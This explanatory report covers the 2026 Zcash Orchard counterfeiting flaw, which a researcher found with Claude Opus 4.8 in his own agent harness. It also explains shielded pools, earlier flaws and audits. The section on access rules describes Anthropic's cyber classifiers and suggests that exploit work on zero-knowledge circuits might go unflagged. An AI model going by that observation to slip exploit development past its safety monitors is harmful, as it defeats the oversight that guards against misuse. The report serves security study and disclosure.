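# The Zcash flaw found with Claude Opus 4.8 and the fall in the token's price

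## How Zcash hides payments and counts its coins

The Zcash counterfeiting flaw was an error in the cryptography of Zcash, a digital currency whose users can hide their payments. It would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins without being detected. The security researcher Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before, and immediately reported it to the engineers who maintain the currency's core software. The network switched off the affected private pool, Orchard, on 2 June and reopened it with a corrected design on 3 June. On 4 June, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) disclosed in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the error had been in Orchard since May 2022 and could have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. The coin then lost more than half its value at its lowest point. Wilcox and colleagues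 think it unlikely that anyone used the flaw before Hornby found it, but cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone did, because of the way Zcash works.

### What a public ledger lets anyone check

Many separate computers, called nodes, keep a cryptocurrency's accounts in place of a bank. Each node holds a copy of the same ledger and applies the same rules to every new batch of payments, or block. Bitcoin's ledger shows the amount of every unspent coin, so anyone who runs a node can add up all the coins and compare the total with the issuance schedule, the published timetable for creating new coins. Every node could therefore detect a bug that created bitcoin outside that schedule, as Blockstream (2026) points out. Blockstream builds bitcoin infrastructure and has a rival privacy product to promote, but this part of its argument relies only on addition and doesn't require trusting the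 company.

Zcash began in October 2016 as an adaptation of bitcoin's software, and its coin, ZEC, has the same limit of 21 million. Users choose between transparent addresses, which work like bitcoin's, and shielded ones, which hide the sender, the recipient and the amount. On 5 April 2026, about 11.4 million of the 16.6 million ZEC in existence were held at transparent addresses, according to a community newsletter, ZecHub's *Zcash Ecosystem Digest* (2026). The bitcoin check therefore worked unchanged for more than two thirds of the coins. Nearly all the rest were in shielded pools, the parts of Zcash where payments are private, and could not be added up directly because the amounts are hidden.

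### One hidden payment from start to finish

Electric Coin Company, the firm that launched Zcash, explains how a network can approve a payment without seeing it. Its explainer, *How Transactions Between Shielded Addresses Work*, follows a payment from Alice to Bob and simplifies a few details, such as making every coin worth exactly one unit.

Alice's coin is a small record, called a note, that holds her address and a random serial number. The nodes never receive the note and store only a hash of it, which anyone with the note can compute but nobody can turn back into the note. The real system uses a commitment, a slightly stronger device that hides the note's contents from outsiders and prevents Alice from changing them later. The nodes keep every commitment permanently, even after the owner spends the coin, because deleting one would reveal which coin had been spent.

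A list that only grows cannot tell the nodes which coins are spent, so they keep a second list, of nullifiers. A nullifier is a number that the owner publishes on spending a coin, and in the simplified scheme it is the hash of the coin's serial number. Since the serial number sits inside the sealed envelope, an onlooker who sees a nullifier cannot tell which commitment it belongs to. The payment then runs like this:

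1. Alice picks a new random serial number and writes a new note, made of that number and Bob's address.
2. She sends the note to Bob privately.
3. She publishes the commitment to Bob's note, together with the nullifier of her own old one.
4. She publishes a proof that she was entitled to do this.
5. Each node looks for the nullifier on its list. If the number is new and the proof is good, the node adds the nullifier to one list and Bob's commitment to the other.

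Without step 4, Alice could invent a number, call it a nullifier, and give Bob a counterfeit coin. Her proof therefore has to show that she knows an address, a secret key and a serial number that meet three conditions: the commitment to the note they form is already on the list, the secret key belongs to the address, and the hash of the serial number is the nullifier she has just published. It is a zero-knowledge proof, which means that it convinces the nodes that all this is true without revealing anything else, including the address, the key, the serial number or which commitment on the list was hers.

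That last point matters a good deal for privacy because there are so many commitments. Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), written for investors, reported 124.1 million in the two main pools at the end of June. Zcash arranges each pool's commitments in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that makes it possible to prove with little computation that an entry is somewhere on a very long list.

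Real notes also carry amounts, so nodes must check that a payment creates no more than it spends. Electric Coin Company's *orchard*, the design book for the Orchard pool, describes the method. Each payment seals its amounts in commitments that nodes can add together without opening, and the proof ties those sealed amounts to the notes.

The flaw broke a requirement in that book that each note have exactly one nullifier. The nodes' only defence against double spending is to check whether they have seen a nullifier before. If Alice could derive two different nullifiers from the same note, both would look new, and she could spend one coin twice.

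### Circuits, constraints and soundness

Before anyone can prove a statement like Alice's, a designer has to turn it into equations. Each equation is called a constraint, and the full set is called a circuit. Orchard's circuit is laid out like a spreadsheet. Zcash's *halo2*, the handbook of Orchard's proof system, describes a rectangular grid of numbers. Some cells hold constants fixed by the designers, some hold public values such as the nullifier, and many hold the payer's secrets and intermediate results. A constraint might require that one cell times another equals a third, or that two cells hold the same number. The payer's wallet fills in the grid and computes a short proof from it. A node checks that proof with a verification key, a piece of data derived from the circuit, and never receives the grid.

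Equations of this kind can express little beyond addition and multiplication. Designers get around this limit by letting the payer supply an answer and then checking it. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 flaws in systems of this type, uses the square root as an example. Suppose a circuit needs the square root of some number X. The payer's software calculates the root in the ordinary way and writes it into a cell, and a constraint requires that the cell times itself equal X. The programmer has to write the calculation and the constraint separately.

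If the designer leaves the constraint out, the cell will accept any number, and the payer can choose how the circuit's results from it will be wrong. Such a cell is called under-constrained. Honest payments still work because the wallet writes the true root, so tests that try only honest payments pass. The gap shows only when someone alters the wallet to write a false number, which largely explains how an omission can remain in working software for years. A constraint may also be too weak. The square root of 9 can be 3 or −3, so if the rest of the circuit assumes 3, the designer needs a further constraint to rule out −3.

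Chaliasos and colleagues drew their cases from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024, and they list under-constrained circuits among the most pressing problems. They blame very low-level tools and a style of programming unlike that of ordinary software. A language for writing circuits may lack even basic types, the labels that in most languages stop a programmer from confusing different kinds of values.

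The property at stake is soundness, which means that the chance of nodes accepting a proof of a false statement is negligible. This protects everyone else from a dishonest payer. Such a proof system should also have completeness, which means that an honest payer can always produce a proof that passes, and zero knowledge, which protects the payer because the proof reveals nothing about the secrets behind it. A missing constraint breaks soundness but does not affect zero knowledge, so a private currency can lose control of its money supply while every user's privacy stays intact. The *orchard* book also treats the two separately, listing "Balance: can I forge money?" as one security question and the privacy questions as others.

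A forger writes false values into the grid and obtains a proof that the nodes accept. The commitment to the forged coin looks like any other on the list, with its amount hidden, and spending the coin looks like any other payment. In a transparent currency, adding up the coins would reveal the extra one, but here the secrecy that protects honest users also hides the forgery. Galaxy Research, the research arm of the investment firm Galaxy Digital, wrote, "You can only see, eventually, that the supply is wrong."

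### The pools and the turnstile

Zcash has had four shielded pools. Each new generation of the cryptography came with a separate pool, and users move their coins to the new pool when their wallets support it. The amounts below are ZecHub's figures for 5 April 2026, about eight weeks before Hornby's discovery.

| Pool | Opened | ZEC in the pool, 5 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprout | October 2016 | 25,409 |
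| Sapling | October 2018 | 612,090 |
| Orchard | 31 May 2022 | 4,537,815 |
| Ironwood | 28 July 2026 | not yet open |

Sprout needed a lot of computing power, and an upgrade in November 2020 restricted its use, according to Blockworks' *Zcash*, a data page on the pools. Sapling made hidden payments much faster to create. Sprout and Sapling both depended on a "trusted setup", a ceremony that produces a secret as a by-product, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. Orchard's proof system needs no such ceremony, so a forger would have to find a mistake in the mathematics or the code. After Hornby found such a mistake, Zcash's developers built Ironwood to replace Orchard.

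The total in each pool is public, although who owns what is hidden. Every transaction must publicly show how much ZEC it moves into or out of a pool, and nodes keep a running balance for each pool. The turnstile rule requires nodes to reject any block that would push one of these balances below zero, so no more ZEC can leave a pool than went in. According to the Zcash Foundation's documentation for its node software, this rule and the limit on new coins per block together keep issuance fixed even if a shielded pool turns out to be flawed.

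The turnstile offers limited protection because it applies only when coins enter or leave a pool, and it cannot tell forged coins from real ones. A forger could withdraw false coins while the pool's balance was still large enough to cover them, and the loss would fall on the last holders to withdraw, who would find the pool empty. Blockworks explains these limits but states in the same report that no counterfeit supply circulated. The turnstile cannot establish that, because it caps how much can leave Orchard without showing what happened inside. Wilcox and colleagues claim only that misuse was unlikely.

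A forger could therefore have taken no more out of Orchard than the pool held. The April count puts 27.3% of all ZEC there. Blockworks gives almost the same amount, roughly 4.53 million ZEC, for the end of March, and BeInCrypto's *Zcash Shielded Supply Hits Record 5.1 Million* still reported about 4.5 million in late May, just before the disclosure. At that article's price of about $618, the pool was worth some $2.8 billion.

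### Who can change the rules

No single body runs Zcash, and a repair takes effect only when the people who operate the nodes install new software. In early April ZecHub counted 91 nodes, split almost evenly between two programs, Zebra and the older zcashd. A soft fork only adds restrictions, so older software still accepts every block that follows the new rules. A hard fork allows something that older software rejects, so nodes that don't upgrade in time drop off the network. TradeInformer's *Zcash patches critical Orchard flaw that could have enabled unlimited counterfeit ZEC* reported that the repair used a soft fork on 2 June to disable Orchard payments and a hard fork on 3 June to restore them. Disabling the payments only added a restriction, but restoring them required a hard fork because the corrected circuit has a new verification key, and nodes that still hold the old key reject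 valid proofs.

Four organisations recur in this report. Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) confirmed the flaw and led the repair. It employs many of Zcash's core engineers, who formed it after the whole Electric Coin Company team resigned in January 2026, according to ZecHub. The Zcash Foundation maintains Zebra and holds the Zcash trademark. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* describes Shielded Labs as a non-profit that funds Zcash development. Shielded Labs had engaged Hornby in April to look for flaws. Project Tachyon is working on an upgrade to reduce the storage and bandwidth Zcash requires, which Blockworks presents as a way for the network to grow.

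## Earlier flaws and reviews, 2016 to April 2026

Orchard's flaw was at least the third in Zcash that could have let someone forge coins. The developers fixed the first before launch. The explanation in *Fixing Vulnerabilities in the Zcash Protocol* (Wilcox, 2016) is by a colleague who signed as "Taylor", almost certainly Hornby. Each note's commitment relied on a 128-bit hash, which was too short. An attacker able to perform about 2⁶⁴ operations, which was feasible even then, could have found two notes with the same commitment and spent one coin twice.

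In the summer of 2016, four consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 45 person-days reviewing Zcash's code. Their report, *Zcash Cryptography and Code Review* (2016), lists 15 issues, two of them high-risk and none critical. Zcash launched that October with another forgery flaw, which nobody at the company noticed for sixteen months.

### The counterfeiting flaw of 2018

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. He was tidying up a presentation for a conference on Curaçao when he spotted a small mathematical mistake in an academic paper, according to Hackett (2019) in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. Sprout, Zcash's first shielded pool, and several other currencies took their proof system from that paper.

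Sprout's setup ceremony produced a secret that its participants had to destroy and a set of public values for making and checking proofs. The paper's setup procedure included some public values that the proof system did not need. Gabizon (2019) showed in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that these extra values broke soundness, because anyone who had them and one valid proof could produce an acceptable proof about any other public input.

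To protect the secret, the six people who ran the ceremony in October 2016 removed the wireless chips from new computers and destroyed the machines afterwards, according to Sophos' *zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). These precautions did not help, because the extra values were in the ceremony's public transcript. Experts also had some warning that proof systems of this family could be flawed, because Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had reported a soundness error in one of them nearly three years before Gabizon's discovery.

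For the next eight months, only four people knew of the flaw: Gabizon, his fellow cryptographer Sean Bowe, the chief executive Zooko Wilcox, and Wilcox's brother Nathan. They took the transcript offline and maintained a cover story that it had been accidentally deleted. They quietly included the fix in Sapling, an already scheduled upgrade that replaced the faulty proof system on 28 October 2018, rather than forcing an emergency upgrade. Even the company's director of security learned of the flaw only after Sapling took effect.

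The secrecy was meant to keep others from exploiting the flaw. Neha Narula, who directed a digital currency research group at MIT, told Hackett that anyone who knows of such a flaw can exploit it fairly easily and anonymously. On 13 November the company warned Komodo and Horizen, the two largest other currencies at risk, and set a 90-day deadline for going public. But it did not warn smaller projects, and one of them, Bitcoin Private, apparently remained vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Wilcox said the company had wanted most of the money at risk to be safe before it told more people.

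The public learned of the flaw on 5 February 2019, eleven months after Gabizon found it, compared with six days for the 2026 flaw. In its announcement, *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the company stressed that users' privacy had never been at risk but conceded that an attacker could have created fake coins "without being detected".

The company did not believe that anyone had done so. MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company’s covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* quotes the company's main argument, that very few people had the cryptographic skill to discover the flaw. Its staff had also watched the total held in the shielded pool, and Wilcox said they had seen no unusually large transfers. They admitted they could not be certain.

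The absence of large transfers is weak evidence, because a rational forger would probably withdraw the false coins a little at a time to avoid crashing the price before cashing out, as a contributor to the Zcash forum explained in *How does turnstile defense against counterfeiting work*. The argument from skill is stronger, but Andrew Miller, a board member of the Zcash Foundation, thought that luck had played a part. He wrote in a message that Sophos reproduced that few people had copied the transcript, and that any analyst could have found the error, which was there on paper.

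### How the turnstile became a rule

One of the first replies to the announcement asked the company to prove that nobody had used the flaw. The company could only repeat its reasons for believing nobody had and point to a policy it had already published. Under Electric Coin Company's *Defense Against Counterfeiting in Shielded Pools*, staff would treat a negative pool balance as proof of forgery and look for the cause. If the bug affected a single pool, they might block all withdrawals from it, and every honest user with coins there would lose them permanently. The turnstile already kept a public count of each pool's balance, but the count could reveal forgery only after false coins had left the pool, and the company would then have had to decide what to do.

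*Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019), dated twenty days after the disclosure, required every node to enforce the turnstile rule, so that the network would block a negative pool balance instead of only revealing it. Electric Coin Company's *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting* scheduled the rule for a software release in early May 2019. The rule was backwards compatible, so it did not need a hard fork. The company presented it as existing policy written into code, and named Gabizon's flaw as the only earlier one it knew of that could have made the rule necessary.

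### Orchard and its auditors

With Orchard, the company set out to remove another source of doubt, the trusted setup. In 2019 Bowe found a way to build proofs without one, which became known as Halo, and in January 2021 the company proposed a new pool that would use it. Electric Coin Company's *A look back NU5 and network sandblasting* lists "making the supply mathematically verifiable" among the goals. The engineers expected NU5, the upgrade that introduced Orchard, to take six or seven months, but it took almost a year and a half.

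Orchard opened on 31 May 2022 with the flaw already in its circuit. The promise of a verifiable supply depended on that circuit being correct.

The company had sought outside opinions on that, as it had for Sapling. NCC Group's *Zcash Overwinter Consensus and Sapling Cryptography Review* (2019) lists nine issues, none above low risk. For Orchard, the company hired two firms and postponed the launch, partly to give auditors more time.

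NCC Group read the specification in the spring of 2021 and began reading the code in June. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) describes a broad examination that included Orchard's elliptic curves, keys, notes, nullifiers, signatures and pool accounting. For the main Orchard code, however, the scope was everything "with the exception of the 'circuit' part". An appendix lists the whole package as in scope, but the only part of the circuit it specifically mentions belongs to a hash function called Poseidon.

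The auditors found no serious issue. Their one medium-risk finding concerned software that reads a new type of address, and the developers fixed it. Of the two low-risk findings, one involved curve functions that nothing in the code yet used, and the other calculations whose timing might leak secrets. Alimi and colleagues also mention that the scope shifted and that the code was unfinished when the second phase began.

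The other firm, QEDIT, which specialises in zero-knowledge proofs, reviewed the circuit. Its team worked intermittently from 21 April to 24 September 2021 and also examined the proof system, the Orchard protocol and the cryptographic building blocks. Electric Coin Company's *NU5 security assessments complete* reported that neither firm had found any serious or critical issue.

The difference in scope matters because of the flaw's location. The official advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), places it in a gadget, a reusable block of constraints, that multiplies points on an elliptic curve. therealyingtong (2022), in *[book] Remove gadgets documentation*, shows that Orchard's design book documented this gadget in its chapter on the circuit until February 2022. At the time of the audits, then, the gadget belonged to the circuit, which NCC Group's main scope left out. QEDIT's scope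 included the gadget, but Wilcox and colleagues date the flaw only from Orchard's activation, so it is unclear whether the code that QEDIT read already contained the error.

Most of the problems that auditors find in such systems are also in the circuits. A *Grant Application* to verify Orchard puts the share at over 80%. The applicant had an interest in a high figure, but the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues also suggests a high share.

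Later reviews mostly covered other code. NCC Group (2023) audited the Zebra node program, mainly to check that it followed the protocol's rules. Least Authority's *OrchardZSA Protocol Final Audit Report* (2025) covered a planned extension of Orchard. Its two reviewers examined the Orchard code only where the extension changed it.

By early May 2026 the developer oxarbitrage had also tried formal verification. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* presents computer-checked proofs that run from the elliptic curves up to the gadgets. Such proofs apply to a formal model of the software, so if the model includes a constraint that the programmers left out, the proof will go through even though the real circuit is broken.

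This record bears on whether anyone exploited the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues doubted that anyone had, and their first reason was that the flaw had evaded "years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers". Wilcox's company had made much the same argument in 2019. Zcash as a whole has had that kind of scrutiny. In April 2026 a member of its forum thanked nearly seventy people for designing, building and reviewing its circuits, including prominent cryptographers such as Dan Boneh and Jens Groth. But the list covers a decade of work on several pools, and it includes Alimi and Pornin, whose main scope had excluded Orchard's circuit.

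One firm did all the published audits of that circuit, working intermittently over five months before launch. Outsiders could read the code for the next four years, but there is little record of who read it carefully. The company's engineers, who knew it best, spent about sixteen months after the launch dealing with a flood of spam transactions that had left some users unable to access their funds. Experts probably examined the circuit much less than the phrase suggests, so the flaw's long survival is weaker evidence that attackers missed it too.

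### Spring 2026

Reports of flaws in Zcash's software became much more frequent in the spring of 2026. According to Shielded Labs, a researcher used AI in March to find a critical flaw in zcashd, the older of the two node programs, that had gone unnoticed for nearly six years. The researcher was evidently Alex "Scalar" Sol, whom *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) credits with reporting a flaw in Sprout verification that month.

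Sol reported several more flaws on 4 April, including one that could have disabled the turnstile. ZODL's engineers patched zcashd, and the Zcash Foundation's engineers patched Zebra. The announcement assured users that nobody could have inflated the supply this way without a separate counterfeiting flaw, and that any breach of the turnstile would have been publicly detectable. The first assurance was weaker than it seemed, because Orchard had contained an undiscovered counterfeiting flaw for almost four years.

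Three other independent researchers found flaws in the node programs that spring, though Shielded Labs specifically credits AI only with the March discovery. A grant-funded security team also wrote in its March report, *[Grant Update] Zcash Ecosystem Security Lead* (2026), that it had been building AI assistance into its audits. The two audits it delivered that month covered other projects, not Orchard's circuit.

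Shielded Labs expected AI to produce many more reports, and possibly attacks, and wanted to act before they came. In April it hired Hornby as a part-time security consultant for three months. He had worked on Zcash since before its launch, first as a security engineer at Electric Coin Company and later, for a year, as the grant-funded Ecosystem Security Lead. He also sat on the board of the Zcash Foundation. Hornby was one of eight people to whom NCC Group had addressed its 2021 review, so he was well placed to know that its main scope excluded the circuit.

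Hornby's main task was to find vulnerabilities and improve how Zcash's organisations handled them, from judging their severity to delivering patches to the companies that run nodes. Shielded Labs wanted the search to continue, alongside other teams' work, until no team was finding anything, so that it could have some confidence that an attacker with off-the-shelf AI tools would not either. One forum member replied that Zcash might already contain a fatal error in its circuits without anyone knowing. Hornby started immediately, combining AI tools with traditional methods, and at the end of May he turned to the Orchard circuit with a model that Anthropic had just released.

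## The discovery, 28 and 29 May 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on Thursday 28 May 2026, at the same price as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026), the model was better at coding but still weaker than Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model. Hornby started using Opus 4.8 to examine the Orchard circuit almost as soon as it came out, and he had found the flaw by Friday evening.

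### From the first alert to the report

Hornby kept a log of the work, which Shielded Labs attached to the disclosure of 4 June and advertised as "the dramatic story of the discovery of the vuln!" The most detailed press account is a CryptoPotato article, which Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News reposted as *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026). The article attributes its details to Hornby and the official disclosure.

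By that account, Hornby had built his own auditing harness, "zcash-full-stack-auditor". A harness is software that gives a model files, instructions and tools, and runs it as one or more agents, which work through a long task without a person directing each step. Hornby set Opus 4.8 to its maximum effort and had it examine the code of halo2, Orchard's proof system, including the Orchard circuit. The agents looked for errors that would leak a user's secrets or let a false proof pass.

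At about 6 p.m. on 29 May, one of the agents flagged what looked like a way to spend the same Orchard coin twice. Such alerts need checking, because many turn out to be wrong. Least Authority's *AI-assisted security auditing in the Zcash ecosystem* describes an audit of the same code that spring, in which the firm's staff rejected a significant number of duplicates and false alarms.

Hornby tested the lead by trying to exploit it, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He began with a similar circuit, moved to the real one, and then ran a complete test in regtest, a mode of Zcash's software that runs a private network with worthless test coins. The exploit repeatedly doubled the value of a note until his test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC, over twice as much as the real Orchard pool contained. He sent none of the test payments to Zcash's main network or its public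 test network.

The private test was convincing because regtest nodes apply the same validation rules as nodes on the main network. A missing constraint can be harmless if another part of the circuit compensates for it, and the test ruled that out. Wilcox and colleagues write that the same tool, run on the main network, would have put unlimited counterfeit ZEC in Hornby's wallet.

The exploit took about six hours to write. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) counts those hours from when Hornby pointed the model at the code, but they more likely began with the alert. The official advisory on GitHub records that he reported the flaw privately to ZODL at 23:53 Mountain time, just under six hours after the 6 p.m. given in the press account, assuming that is also Mountain time. Wilcox and colleagues write that he disclosed the flaw "immediately". If these times are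 right, he either spent the evening confirming the flaw before reporting it or sent the report while he was still finishing the exploit. ZODL acknowledged the report at 06:30 the next morning.

### Who did what

Claude found the flaw in the sense that an agent running Opus 4.8 was the first to point it out, but Hornby had decided where the agent should look. He picked the circuit that every Orchard payment has to satisfy, out of several large repositories of Zcash code.

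It isn't clear how much of the code Hornby had the model review. Wilcox and colleagues describe "a highly targeted review of the Orchard circuit", while according to the press account he pointed the model at the whole halo2 implementation. Both descriptions cover the faulty code, but if the review was narrower, Hornby's judgement deserves more of the credit.

He also wrote the harness and the prompts and checked whether the lead was real. The model read the circuit, identified the problem and helped write the exploit. Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News reports that the model needed little guidance beyond a few hints. But a hint from someone who has worked on Zcash for a decade can save a lot of time, so we can't tell from this how far the model would have got alone.

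BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which the expert built the framework and directed the investigation while the AI checked large numbers of individual constraints. This division seems sensible for such a flaw, because finding a missing constraint requires checking one value after another to see whether anything constrains it, and a human reviewer can easily lose concentration before reaching the one that matters.

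BlockSec goes further and concludes that neither the expert nor the AI would have been enough alone, because human reviewers had missed the flaw for years and earlier runs with older models hadn't found it either. That doesn't follow, because neither failure shows what Opus 4.8 would have done without an expert. BlockSec also sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in the view that clients still need experts.

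Most public information about how Hornby and the AI divided the work comes from Hornby and the organisation that hired him. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* reports that Zcash had not independently verified the AI's role. GitHub's advisory credits Hornby with the discovery and names the engineers who led the repair, but does not mention an AI model.

### Who could use Opus 4.8

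Wilcox and colleagues thought the flaw was unlikely to have been misused earlier, partly because Hornby had used "the most recent AI tools, available only to white-hat security researchers". White-hat researchers look for flaws so they can be fixed. The description does not fit Opus 4.8, the only model the disclosure names. Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers* reported that it was available to all users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, calls it Anthropic's most capable general-access model to date.

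Anthropic did restrict what people could do with the model. Automated classifiers monitor its use and sort risky cybersecurity work into three categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as developing computer worms, which Anthropic blocks by default.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing software exploits. Anthropic blocks this by default too, but security professionals can apply for an exemption.
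- **Dual use**, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic does not block by default.

From 28 May, anyone with access to Opus 4.8 could have asked it to look for flaws in Orchard under these rules. Writing a working exploit, as Hornby did the next day, would normally have required an exemption.

Anthropic grants exemptions through its free Cyber Verification Program. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says the company aims to answer applications within two business days. Opus 4.8 came out on a Thursday and Hornby had his exploit by about midnight on Friday, so if he had an exemption, he had probably obtained it for an earlier model. That would have been possible because, as Anthropic later explained, a single level of access covered both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

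The disclosure does not mention whether Hornby had an exemption. He may not have needed one if the classifiers did not flag his work as exploit development. Anthropic's published tests of the classifiers used browsers and other conventional software, and an exploit for a zero-knowledge circuit looks quite different.

The safeguards were strict on conventional software. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a short description of a known vulnerability and asked it to reproduce the flaw. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78.8% of cases with the safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. An ordinary user could therefore have asked the model to read code for flaws, but the safeguards might well have blocked an attempt to demonstrate one.

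The white-hat claim is therefore wrong about the model itself, though it could be right about permission to write exploits, and Hornby used his own harness. The release date supports Wilcox and colleagues better than the access rules do, because the public could not use Opus 4.8 until the day before Hornby reported the flaw.

Anthropic has kept a similar policy for Opus 5, a later model. Users at every level of access can search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is sold. Orchard's source code is public, so the same search would still be allowed.

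### What Anthropic's tests had shown

The release documents did not present Opus 4.8 as a breakthrough in hacking. In the System Card, Anthropic describes it as slightly stronger than Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and much weaker than Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. These are the results of three of its tests, all with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
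|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 for exploiting known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, standard version | 3.46 | 5.02 | 9.55 |
| CyberGym: share of 1,507 known flaws reproduced at the first attempt | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: share of attempts that produced a full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

In all three tests, the model starts from a flaw that someone has already found. A fourth test, OSS-Fuzz, is closer to Hornby's search because the model gets no clues about specific flaws. Anthropic gave the models about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and asked them to find a vulnerability and begin turning it into an exploit. Opus 4.8 scored zero on 61.5% of the targets, compared with 23.3% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 roughly equal to Opus 4.7.

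So the new model was not clearly better than the old one on the test most like Hornby's task. The resemblance is limited, though, because models score points on OSS-Fuzz by crashing a program or gaining control of its memory, and a missing constraint causes no crash. To find one, a model has to compare what the equations enforce with what they are supposed to enforce.

That is closer to mathematics than to most hacking, and Opus 4.8 may have improved more at it than its cybersecurity scores suggest. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its general capability tests, which included tests of software engineering and reasoning. None of the four cybersecurity tests used a zero-knowledge circuit.

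### Would an older model have found it?

The timing is the most obvious reason to think Hornby found the flaw because of Opus 4.8. If he had been equally likely to find it on any day of his three-month engagement, the chance of finding it on the day of the release or the day after would have been about 2 in 90. But the release also gave him a reason to start a new search. Wilcox and colleagues say he used the model for a targeted review shortly after it came out, so he may have succeeded because of the new model, the narrower search or both.

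A failed attempt with an older model would be more direct evidence. BlockSec says that earlier audits of the same circuit with older models missed the flaw, but it names neither the models nor the auditors. The audits might have been Hornby's own runs in April and May, with much the same harness, or another team's work with different tools. Hornby's own runs would be much better evidence that the model mattered. Wilcox and colleagues write that Hornby had been using AI-assisted methods since April, but they don't say whether he had tried them on this circuit.

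Least Authority's audit is the closest comparison available. Zcash Community Grants, which funds work on the currency, had asked the firm to test how well AI could help review five repositories. These included halo2, which contained the faulty code, and the auditors paid particular attention to the soundness of the proof system. The project lasted seven weeks, and the team spent two or three of them collecting leads with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The firm sent its final reports on 29 May, the day Hornby found the flaw, and had no chance to use Opus 4.8.

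The reports contained 47 confirmed issues. Eleven were in the orchard repository, none rated above medium, and two were in halo2, one rated high and the other low. The high-rated issue in halo2 probably wasn't Hornby's flaw, although Least Authority's public summary doesn't describe the issues individually, so it can't be used to confirm this. The firm had already sent its most serious findings to Zcash developers in interim reports, and a way to counterfeit coins would surely have led to an emergency repair before Hornby's report. GitHub's advisory also credits the discovery to him alone.

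If Least Authority did miss the flaw, its use of older models is only one possible reason. Its team had to cover five repositories in a few weeks, and it later suggested narrowing future audits to the most security-critical components, much as Hornby had narrowed his. It also used different prompts and software from his.

There is also evidence that older models can find serious flaws with the right software around them. AI had already helped a researcher find a critical flaw in zcashd in March, two months before Opus 4.8 came out. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC Blog, 2026) argues that much of the ability attributed to the newest models comes from this surrounding software, called the harness. It reports that the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, as well as GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, reproduced discoveries credited to more advanced models. The same method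 also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

The new finds are better evidence, since a flaw is easier to find again once someone has announced it. The researcher was also promoting their own framework. The well-known example in the article is a memory error in the OpenBSD operating system, and finding such errors doesn't show that the same models would have noticed a missing constraint in Orchard.

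Even a direct comparison could mislead if it used only a few runs, because a model can give different answers to the same request. If Opus 4.7 had a one in five chance of finding the flaw in each run, three runs would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model could not find it. Opus 4.8 could also have found the flaw in a lucky run.

The published accounts show that Opus 4.8 could find the flaw when Hornby was directing it, but the discovery coming one day after the model's release does not by itself show that he needed the new model. A fair test would run several models through the same harness many times, with the same target and no hints. It would use the code from before the repair and exclude models whose training data included the disclosure. None of the accounts reports such a test.

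## What the flaw was and what it allowed

Hornby had found a single missing constraint in the Orchard circuit. In one part, the circuit multiplied a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, but it never checked that the payer had started from the right point. Anyone who knew this could have spent the same Orchard coin repeatedly and, in some circumstances, other people's coins.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-54496, under the security industry's standard numbering system for publicly known flaws. GitHub published its advisory on 6 July 2026 and rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added the flaw on 17 July. NVD's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026) classifies it as "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity" but doesn't give a score of its own.

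The rating measures how easily someone who already knew of the flaw could exploit it and how much harm they could do, not how hard the flaw was to find. GitHub judged that an attacker could exploit it over the internet, without special access or a mistake by a victim. It rated the harm to integrity (here, the correctness of the accounts) as high, to availability as low and to confidentiality as none. The availability rating is debatable, because the same advisory states that the flaw did not directly affect availability. With no harm to availability, the standard formula would give 8.6, which counts as high rather than critical.

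### What the check was for

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a very large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding the point to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly even when the number is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. A user can therefore publish the result and keep the number secret.

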